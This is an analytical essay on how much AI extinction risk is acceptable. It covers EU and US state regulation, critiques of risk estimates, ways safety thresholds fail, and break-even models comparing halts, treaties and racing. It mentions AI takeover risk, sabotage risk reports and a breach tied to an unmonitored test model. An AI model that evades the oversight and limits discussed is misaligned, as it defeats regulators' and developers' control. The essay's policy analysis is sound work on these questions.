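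The EU comes closest to a rule about acceptable risk. Companies can sign its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define levels of risk in advance, mainly by capability, and allow a safety margin. They may develop or sell a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, but the code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe. The AI Act itself presumes that a model may pose a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and the developer must then meet stricter requirements. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). A regulator could therefore challenge a company's judgement that a risk is acceptable, but would have no official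 maximum probability to compare it with.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers any “foreseeable and material risk” that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It sets a threshold for the size of the harm but does not specify how probable a risk must be to count as “material”. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. This makes whatever a company writes in its framework legally binding, which also gives it a reason to write vaguely. Anthropic handles such legal requirements in separate documents, so its voluntary policy is not automatically enforceable.

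From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and will also require annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor can find that a company broke its own rules, but that does not help if the rules permit too much risk. A $1 million fine would hardly deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

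Legislators could write a probability into law, as regulators of other dangers do, but they might disagree about the number. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people becomes unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year under British limits for transporting dangerous substances, and at 1 in a billion a year under Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels.

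### When nobody trusts the estimate

A risk limit can stop a project only if someone can compare an estimate of the project's risk with the limit. After Hubinger estimated the risk at more than 10% in September 2026, several critics argued that no such estimate deserves any weight.

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, points out that epidemiologists could compare Covid-19 with earlier outbreaks, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI. Gold thinks warning people about AI is reasonable but attaching a made-up number is irresponsible, because the public will mistake it for an expert finding. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls such a figure “a hunch with a percent sign” and argues that averaging many hunches does not improve them. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, individual answers in nearly every group ranged from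 0% to about 75%.

Sebastian Benthall objects that the people quoting these numbers have not said what the danger is. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, he treats risk as the product of a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. If AI helped somebody build a lethal virus, the virus would be the direct hazard, and AI researchers are not the experts on whether such a virus is feasible.

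The critics are right that Hubinger's 10% is not a measured failure rate, but their objection applies equally to a company's claim that its risk is low. If no estimate is reliable, nobody can show that a launch meets a limit of 1 in 10,000, and somebody still has to decide whether it goes ahead. Without an estimate, a company that launches accepts whatever the risk turns out to be, and a regulator who forbids the launch sets a limit close to zero.

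A range of estimates can sometimes show whether a launch meets the limit, even without a precise figure. If credible estimates run from 0.1% to 20% and the limit is 1 in 10,000, even the lowest estimate exceeds it. If the limit is 5%, it falls within the range, so the rule has to specify which end counts. A cautious regulator would use the high end, but would then need some way to exclude badly argued estimates, or one pessimist could block every launch.

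The rule can also put the burden of proof on the developer. OpenAI accepted this burden when it tightened the monitoring of Astra because it could not rule out critical capabilities. It concluded that Astra had them more than three weeks later. Anthropic did something similar in February 2026. It said that ruling out that a model had crossed its earlier threshold for automated research was getting harder and “more subjective than we would like”, so it had committed to writing sabotage risk reports for all clearly more capable models, whether or not they crossed the threshold. However, a rule that requires proof no developer can provide is effectively a ban.

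Outside assessors can make an estimate harder to manipulate. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting a risk into steps and having different people estimate each one. For a biological attack, one group might estimate how much a model helps with acquiring a pathogen and another how much it helps with releasing it. No single assessor could then easily push the total toward a convenient figure. Splitting the estimate would also partly answer Benthall's objection, since virologists could estimate the steps that depend on virology.

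An outside assessor needs access and independence. In autumn 2026 METR spent about 11 weeks analysing Anthropic's internal data, and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster, which may well be true. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement without seeing that evidence, and METR has no power to stop a project.

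### How limits fail

Even a well-chosen limit can fail, and outsiders can often spot the signs:

- **The wording is too loose to break.** The company cannot name in advance a test result that would make it stop.
- **The company changes the limit as models reach it.** OpenAI began rewriting its framework as its models approached thresholds that mostly date from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Some changes are sensible, so the thing to check is whether the new version permits something that the old one prohibited.
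- **Estimates land just below the limit.** In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its research was accelerating by less than the factor of two in its threshold. METR calculated from the private version of the report that the factor was 1.97, Zinner writes. METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned against that view.
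- **The company notices too late.** Anthropic told investors that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- **The rule covers the wrong stage.** The OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face breach was still in testing, and nobody was monitoring it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A rule that applied only at release would have come too late.
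- **Small risks add up.** Each report compares a model with its predecessor or with competitors' models, and none gives the total risk.
- **Nothing happens when a model crosses the limit.** The company keeps the same schedule for training and release as before.

Some of these failures are unrelated to the quality of the estimates. A law could require each company to state in advance which work it will stop when a model crosses a limit, and who outside the company must agree before it resumes. Legislators could write that requirement now, even if nobody ever finds a reliable way to estimate the probability of extinction.

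## Testing whether the threshold decides between halting and racing

Two people who tolerate the same risk of extinction can disagree about whether to halt AI development or race ahead if they differ on how dangerous a launch would be, what rivals would do, or what researchers could achieve with more time. People who want to halt therefore do not necessarily accept less risk than people who want to race.

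### A ten-year halt or a launch today

Suppose a superintelligence is ready today, and the world can either launch it now or halt for ten years and then launch it. The following numbers are only an illustration:

- During the halt, safety research removes about 10% of the remaining launch risk each year. After ten years, 35% of today's risk remains.
- Ordinary causes kill 2.5% of the people now alive each year, or 22% of them over the ten years.
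- The background extinction risk is 0.1% a year, or about 1% over the ten years.

Let p be the risk of extinction if the launch happens today. Someone who counts only people alive now compares the average person's chance of living to see a successful launch:

- Launch now: 1 − p
- Halt first: 0.78 × (1 − 0.35p)

The two choices are equal when p is about 30%. Someone who gives nearly all the weight to future people cares mainly about whether humanity survives. Individual deaths hardly affect that, so 0.99 replaces 0.78, and the choices become equal when p is about 1.5%.

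| Risk today | Risk after the halt | Living people's chance: launch now / halt | Humanity's chance: launch now / halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.35% | 99% / 78% | 99.0% / 98.7% |
| 5% | 1.75% | 95% / 77% | 95% / 97% |
| 20% | 7% | 80% / 73% | 80% / 92% |
| 40% | 14% | 60% / 67% | 60% / 85% |

Both people would launch now if the risk of extinction were below 1.5% and halt if it were above 30%, so outside that range the choice depends on the estimate of the risk. Within the range, they would choose differently even if they agreed about every fact, because they disagree about whose interests count.

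The range is probably narrower than this. With the more realistic death rate of 1% a year, the upper figure falls from 30% to about 14%. People can also choose a halt shorter than ten years. At a 25% risk, someone who counts only living people prefers an immediate launch to the ten-year halt, but would do slightly better by waiting two or three years.

A person might instead refuse any launch with a risk above 1%, whatever the average outcome. If the risk is 20% today, the ten-year halt would reduce it to 7%, so this person would want to wait about 28 years.

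### Where the published estimates fall

Most of the well-known estimates fall between 1.5% and 30%:

| Estimate | Probability | Position |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Below 0.01% | Below the range |
| Superforecasters, extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | Below the range |
| AI researchers, 2023 median | 5% | Within it |
| Hubinger, extinction within ten years | Above 10% | Within it or above |
| Hinton | 10–20% | Within it |
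| Musk | Up to 20% | Within it |
| Amodei, things going “really, really badly” | 25% | Within it |
| Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy | Close to 100% | Above the range |

The estimates in a later survey also fall largely within or above the range. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that over half of 1,580 AI researchers surveyed in 2024 put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more.

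None of these people gave a number for p, the risk of launching a superintelligence today. Their estimates usually allow for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence, and for safety research done before anyone does, so we can't conclude from them that values explain most of the argument about AI.

Both allowances can make a large difference. Suppose someone estimates a 10% risk of extinction within ten years and a 50% chance that anyone launches superintelligence in that time. The risk if someone does is then 20%. If they expect five more years of research before the launch, with each year removing 10% of the remaining risk, launching the same system today would carry a risk of about 34%. An estimate that seemed to be in the middle of the range is now above it, and both people in the example would halt.

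Other corrections lower the figure. Even if all of Amodei's 25% were the risk of AI takeover, Redwood Research's guesses would imply an extinction risk of about 6%. Two people who quote 10% and 25% may therefore agree about p. We can't tell whether their values differ until both have answered the same question.

### Whether a halt would hold

So far everyone has kept to the halt. Suppose instead that it might break down and end in a launch with a 25% risk, because a secret project or a careless developer gets there first. If launching today carries a 20% risk and h is the chance that the halt holds, the risk with a halt is

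0.07h + 0.25(1 − h)

This is below 20% only if h is above 28%. Background risk would raise the 28% slightly. A person's risk tolerance does not affect this result. A halt with only a one-in-five chance of holding carries a higher risk of extinction than racing, whether the person would accept a 1% risk or a 15% risk.

The lower the present risk, the more reliable a halt must be. If the present risk is 10%, the halt needs a 70% chance of holding. But a failed halt may do less harm than this calculation assumes. If safety research continued for five years before the halt broke down, the 20% risk might have fallen to 12%, and even the failed halt would have helped. The effect of a failed halt depends largely on whether the breakdown puts worse developers in the lead.

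The most detailed plan for an enforceable halt comes from the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training any AI with more than 10^24 computing operations, slightly fewer than some 2025 models used, and monitor training above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 top AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. People could still use existing AI.

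Scher and colleagues think an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pact between the United States and China that nobody enforced in other countries would probably gain a couple of years. In the ten-year example, six months of research lowers a 20% risk to 19%, and two years lowers it to 16%. Even supporters of a halt therefore have reason to doubt that one country stopping alone would achieve much directly.

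They admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist yet. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, which collects responses to a different proposal for an international slowdown, lists the objections that America would never agree and that China wouldn't either. These are guesses about politics, but they affect the 28% test more than anyone's view of acceptable risk does.

### How a pause could backfire

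Even a pause that governments agree to could make things worse. Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, might backfire. The table groups these and gives the closest answers from people who favour stopping. Several of the answers come from Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers and wrote *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026).

| How it could backfire | Answer |
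|---|---|
| The pause comes too early, seems pointless and makes people unwilling to pause later | Grace thinks stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding stopping too much |
| Bad regulation adds paperwork without reducing the real risks | Grace says badly designed rules would often slow AI anyway |
| Work moves underground, to less careful countries, or to the military through an exemption | The treaty would bind governments too, with sanctions for countries that stay out |
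| Countries cheat, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating | The United States and China would each verify compliance independently |
| Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI leaps ahead when the pause ends, or dangerous AI runs on ordinary computers | The treaty would track chips and restrict research on algorithms |
| Enforcement creates a powerful apparatus of control | Scher and colleagues accept some risk of this, but think the present course is riskier |
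| A recession makes people more pessimistic and hostile | Scher and colleagues accept the economic cost, and would keep existing AI available |
| People remain exposed for longer to other dangers, including misuse of existing AI | Scher and colleagues consider superintelligence the greater danger |
| The campaign intensifies rivalry between countries, produces extremists, unites AI companies against safety researchers, or discredits its supporters if no disaster follows | Grace thinks involving the public is not very dangerous |
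| A temporary pause becomes permanent | Grace thinks people would not forget a technology that valuable |

The answers about cheating and relocation are good if governments adopt something like the full treaty, but they do not apply to a weaker pause that covers only one country or leaves out research on algorithms. Scher and colleagues warn that new methods of developing AI could make their proposed agreement less effective, and that monitoring gets harder the longer governments wait.

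Grace's answer about public campaigns is weaker. Even a peaceful campaign can prompt companies to unite against it, and someone who predicts disaster by a certain date will lose credibility if it doesn't happen. But Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of the 14 failures are. He also says that a failed campaign might do some good, for example by attracting money for safety research. People designing a pause can use his list to guard against these failures, but it doesn't show that a pause would probably fail.

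### Joining a race to make it safer

Suppose a company expects a rival to launch superintelligence with a 25% risk of extinction. It believes that joining the race would lower the overall risk to 23%, because it could lead or set a good example. The company could then join however little risk it tolerates, because staying out would leave everyone facing 25%.

Amodei makes this kind of argument for Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says that by building AI carefully, the company could make the total risk lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and says that those companies then become more interested in the practice. This may well happen, but the evidence comes from the head of Anthropic, who is using it to justify the company's existence.

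The benefit also has to exceed the harm of speeding up other companies. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company accelerates the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic draws other companies into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to adopt better practices. If Anthropic's presence made rivals skip tests and raised the risk from 25% to 27%, it should stay out, again regardless of how much risk it would accept.

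In autumn 2026 this question became a public argument about what safety-minded companies should do. Alexander opposed the view that they should stop building advanced AI even if others carry on, which he called SURA, for “Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness”. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, and that many of the good outcomes involve careful companies keeping their lead. In a reply quoted by Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander ranks a pause that includes governments first and one among the most safety-minded companies second, so he supports racing only as a fallback.

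The economics blogger Nicholas Decker also opposes stopping alone. In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), he argues that companies need a lead to take precautions, and that if the leaders paused, trailing companies would catch up and take more risks. He also considers an immediate pause less urgent because he sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years. Mechanize sponsored the post, which advertises jobs at the company, though Decker says his views are independent.

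Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Alexander's fallback is in practice the same as an openly nationalist race. In both, people who consider themselves the good side hurry to build something dangerous before the bad side does. The other side can reason the same way, so if every developer compares itself with a rival it trusts less, all of them can have a reason to hurry, and their haste can make everyone less safe.

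The company in the example has a third option, which is to stop publicly in the hope that others follow. Suppose this could lead to a ten-year halt that cuts the risk from 25% to about 9%. Stopping would then be better than racing if the chance of it working were above about 12%. Nobody knows the real chance, but 12% is low enough that a company should not dismiss the idea just because it will probably fail.

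A pause needs a lower chance of starting a wider halt if the company can reverse it. Geoffrey Irving, in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), describes a pause in which a company stops work on capabilities, moves staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if nobody follows. If the company lost only half of its two-point safety advantage in a failed attempt, the pause would need about a 7% chance of starting a wider halt. Irving admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were following, which companies don't usually do well.

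Some people reject this whole calculation. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström, who also criticised Bostrom's paper, argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid it, “and do so unconditionally”. On this view, building superintelligence at a 23% risk is wrong even if somebody else would have built it at 25%. This disagreement about values concerns responsibility for a risk rather than how large a risk is tolerable.

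### A permanent ban, and waiting that achieves nothing

A ten-year halt and a permanent ban also have different risk thresholds. Someone who counts only the years that living people can expect should prefer the ten-year halt to an immediate launch once the risk exceeds 30%. Under Bostrom's simplest model, the same person should prefer a permanent ban only above 97%, because the ban permanently gives up the chance of a 1,400-year life. At a 60% risk, they could consistently support the halt and oppose the ban.

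It therefore matters whether a temporary halt would end, and the forum writer wolajacy thinks it might not. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), wolajacy argues that rapid progress depends on investment, that frightened investors would be hard to win back, and that a pause would therefore probably mean an “AI winter”, a long collapse in funding. AI would then advance only through slow improvements in computer chips. Wolajacy concludes that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk to humanity's existence.

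Grace sees little danger that a pause would become permanent. She compares the fear to that of a person on fire who refuses to be put out in case they can never get warm again. AI research also survived funding collapses in the 1970s and late 1980s. A treaty could last longer than a funding slump, however. Bostrom notes that governments could keep extending one indefinitely without ever declaring the ban permanent.

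Even if never building superintelligence were as bad as extinction, some risk of a permanent halt would be worth taking. At a 20% launch risk, humanity has an 80% chance of a good outcome if it launches now and a 92% chance if it halts first and the halt eventually ends. Someone who counts future people should then support the halt unless they think it has more than a 13% chance of becoming permanent. At a 10% launch risk, that figure falls to 6%.

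The halt also depends on safety research making progress. The next table shows how the two break-even figures change with the rate.

| Launch risk removed each year | Share left after ten years | Halt is better for living people if p is above | Halt is better for future people if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Never | Never |
| 2% | 82% | 61% | 5% |
| 10% | 35% | 30% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 11% | 24% | 1.1% |

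If research makes no progress, a delay only adds deaths and background risk. The remaining choice is between launching now and never launching, and it depends heavily on how much risk one tolerates. At a 20% risk, someone with a fixed 1% limit would never launch, while someone who added up expected years of life would go ahead.

A halt might slow safety research, because researchers need capable models to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says that pausing in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he considers current models a rich source of insight. The proposed treaty would leave existing AI in use, so researchers could keep studying it, but they might learn less about the stronger systems they most need to understand.

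### Whether a different tolerance would change real plans

Each of the following plans combines a risk estimate with beliefs about rivals and about waiting. Aschenbrenner presents his plan in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, where he argues that the United States must reach superintelligence before China and use its lead to make the technology safe.

| Plan | Estimate of the risk | Tolerance | Rivals | What waiting achieves |
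|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares: a treaty to stop | Near-certain extinction with present methods | No number, but the treaty's drafters reject 10% | Every country must stop | Time to solve alignment, possibly decades |
| Bostrom: fast development, then a late pause | Tries values from 1% to 99% | About 19% at launch in the basic model | Competition largely sets the pace until AGI | A burst of safety progress once AGI exists |
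| Aschenbrenner: a national race | Alignment is solvable, but could go wrong in a rush | No number | China must not win | A lead leaves time for safety work |
| Amodei: a short delay | 25% that things go very badly, but good choices could make the risks “very small” | No number | American rivals are months apart, and China is usually within a year | An extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk |
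| wolajacy: press on | Moderate | Would accept a moderate risk | Not the main concern | Funding collapses, perhaps for good |

Yudkowsky and Soares would probably keep their plan at almost any tolerance for extinction risk, because it rests almost entirely on their view that the risk is so high. A 99% risk would exceed even the 97% limit in Bostrom's simplest model. Bostrom notes that although their treaty has no end date, they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, perhaps with help from people genetically engineered for exceptional intelligence.

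Scher and colleagues also defend the treaty to readers who put the risk at only 10%. At that level, a reader's tolerance for risk does matter. In the ten-year example, someone who counts only living people would launch at 10%, while someone who counts future people would halt. Scher and colleagues say that accepting a 10% risk would be wholly inconsistent with how society manages other dangers, such as nuclear power. Readers who think the promised medical benefits make AI different could accept their estimate and still reject the treaty.

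Bostrom's plan would change the most. If AGI existed today with a 50% risk, his 1.3-year pause would reduce the risk to 26%. If he also counted future people, with the same safety progress, a background risk of 0.1% a year and no discounting, the best pause would be about 78 years, which is longer than most people have left to live. AGI would then launch with a risk of just under 5%.

The case for Aschenbrenner's race depends more on what China would do. If an American lead lowers the risk of extinction from 25% to 23%, and no treaty is possible, even someone with a very low tolerance for that risk can support the race. If racing raises the risk, the choice depends on values again. Suppose China would launch at a 20% risk if America stopped, while a race between them would carry a 30% risk. Then someone should support the race only if they think a future dominated by an authoritarian state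 is less than seven-eighths as good as a free one. Anyone who shared Compton's reported preference for Nazi slavery over a chance of ending humanity would reject the race.

An agreement that both countries kept would be safer than either of these races. So a supporter of the national race and a supporter of the treaty may want the same outcome but disagree about whether China would keep its word. Inspections could change the race supporter's mind without changing how much risk they would accept.

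Amodei's plan is harder to test because he gives no limit. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", citing AI's benefits and the danger of authoritarian states building it first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his November announcement, which delayed the first stage of training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

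The forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect a much smaller effect on the technology. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median delay of only two or three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, because other research continues. Lifland thinks the model understates the delay slightly. In the ten-year example, two or three days of safety research would lower a 25% risk by about 0.02 percentage points. The delay would still be worthwhile, because it would prevent about 1.5 million expected deaths at launch, while roughly 400,000 people would die of ordinary causes during it. But so small a reduction would hardly satisfy anyone who thinks a 25% risk is intolerable.

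Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland expects that, if Anthropic kept doing this, it would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two weeks and AI that automates nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both delays are far shorter than the year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk.

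Even a year or two would be enough only if safety research moved fast. Two years would cut a 25% risk to 20% if research removed 10% of the remaining risk each year, or to about 6% if it halved the risk each year. Lifland wants an immediate pause in AI research while governments negotiate, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. Amodei also says that the risk should be very small, so he and Lifland may accept similar levels of risk but disagree about how quickly anyone can reach them.

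A lower tolerance would give Amodei a reason to use more of Anthropic's lead for safety, but it would not by itself give him a reason to quit as long as he believed that less careful developers would take over. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei says the United States has other ways to slow China down and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. If he is right, fear of China does not explain why the delay is six weeks and not six months, though competition with other American companies might.

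The case **wolajacy** makes for pressing on would change for someone with a strict limit, such as 1%, who would rather never have superintelligence than take a moderate risk. For most other people, it depends on whether a pause would end. If funding came back after ten years and research had cut a 20% risk to 7%, someone who cared about future generations would have good reason to wait, even if they would accept the 20%.
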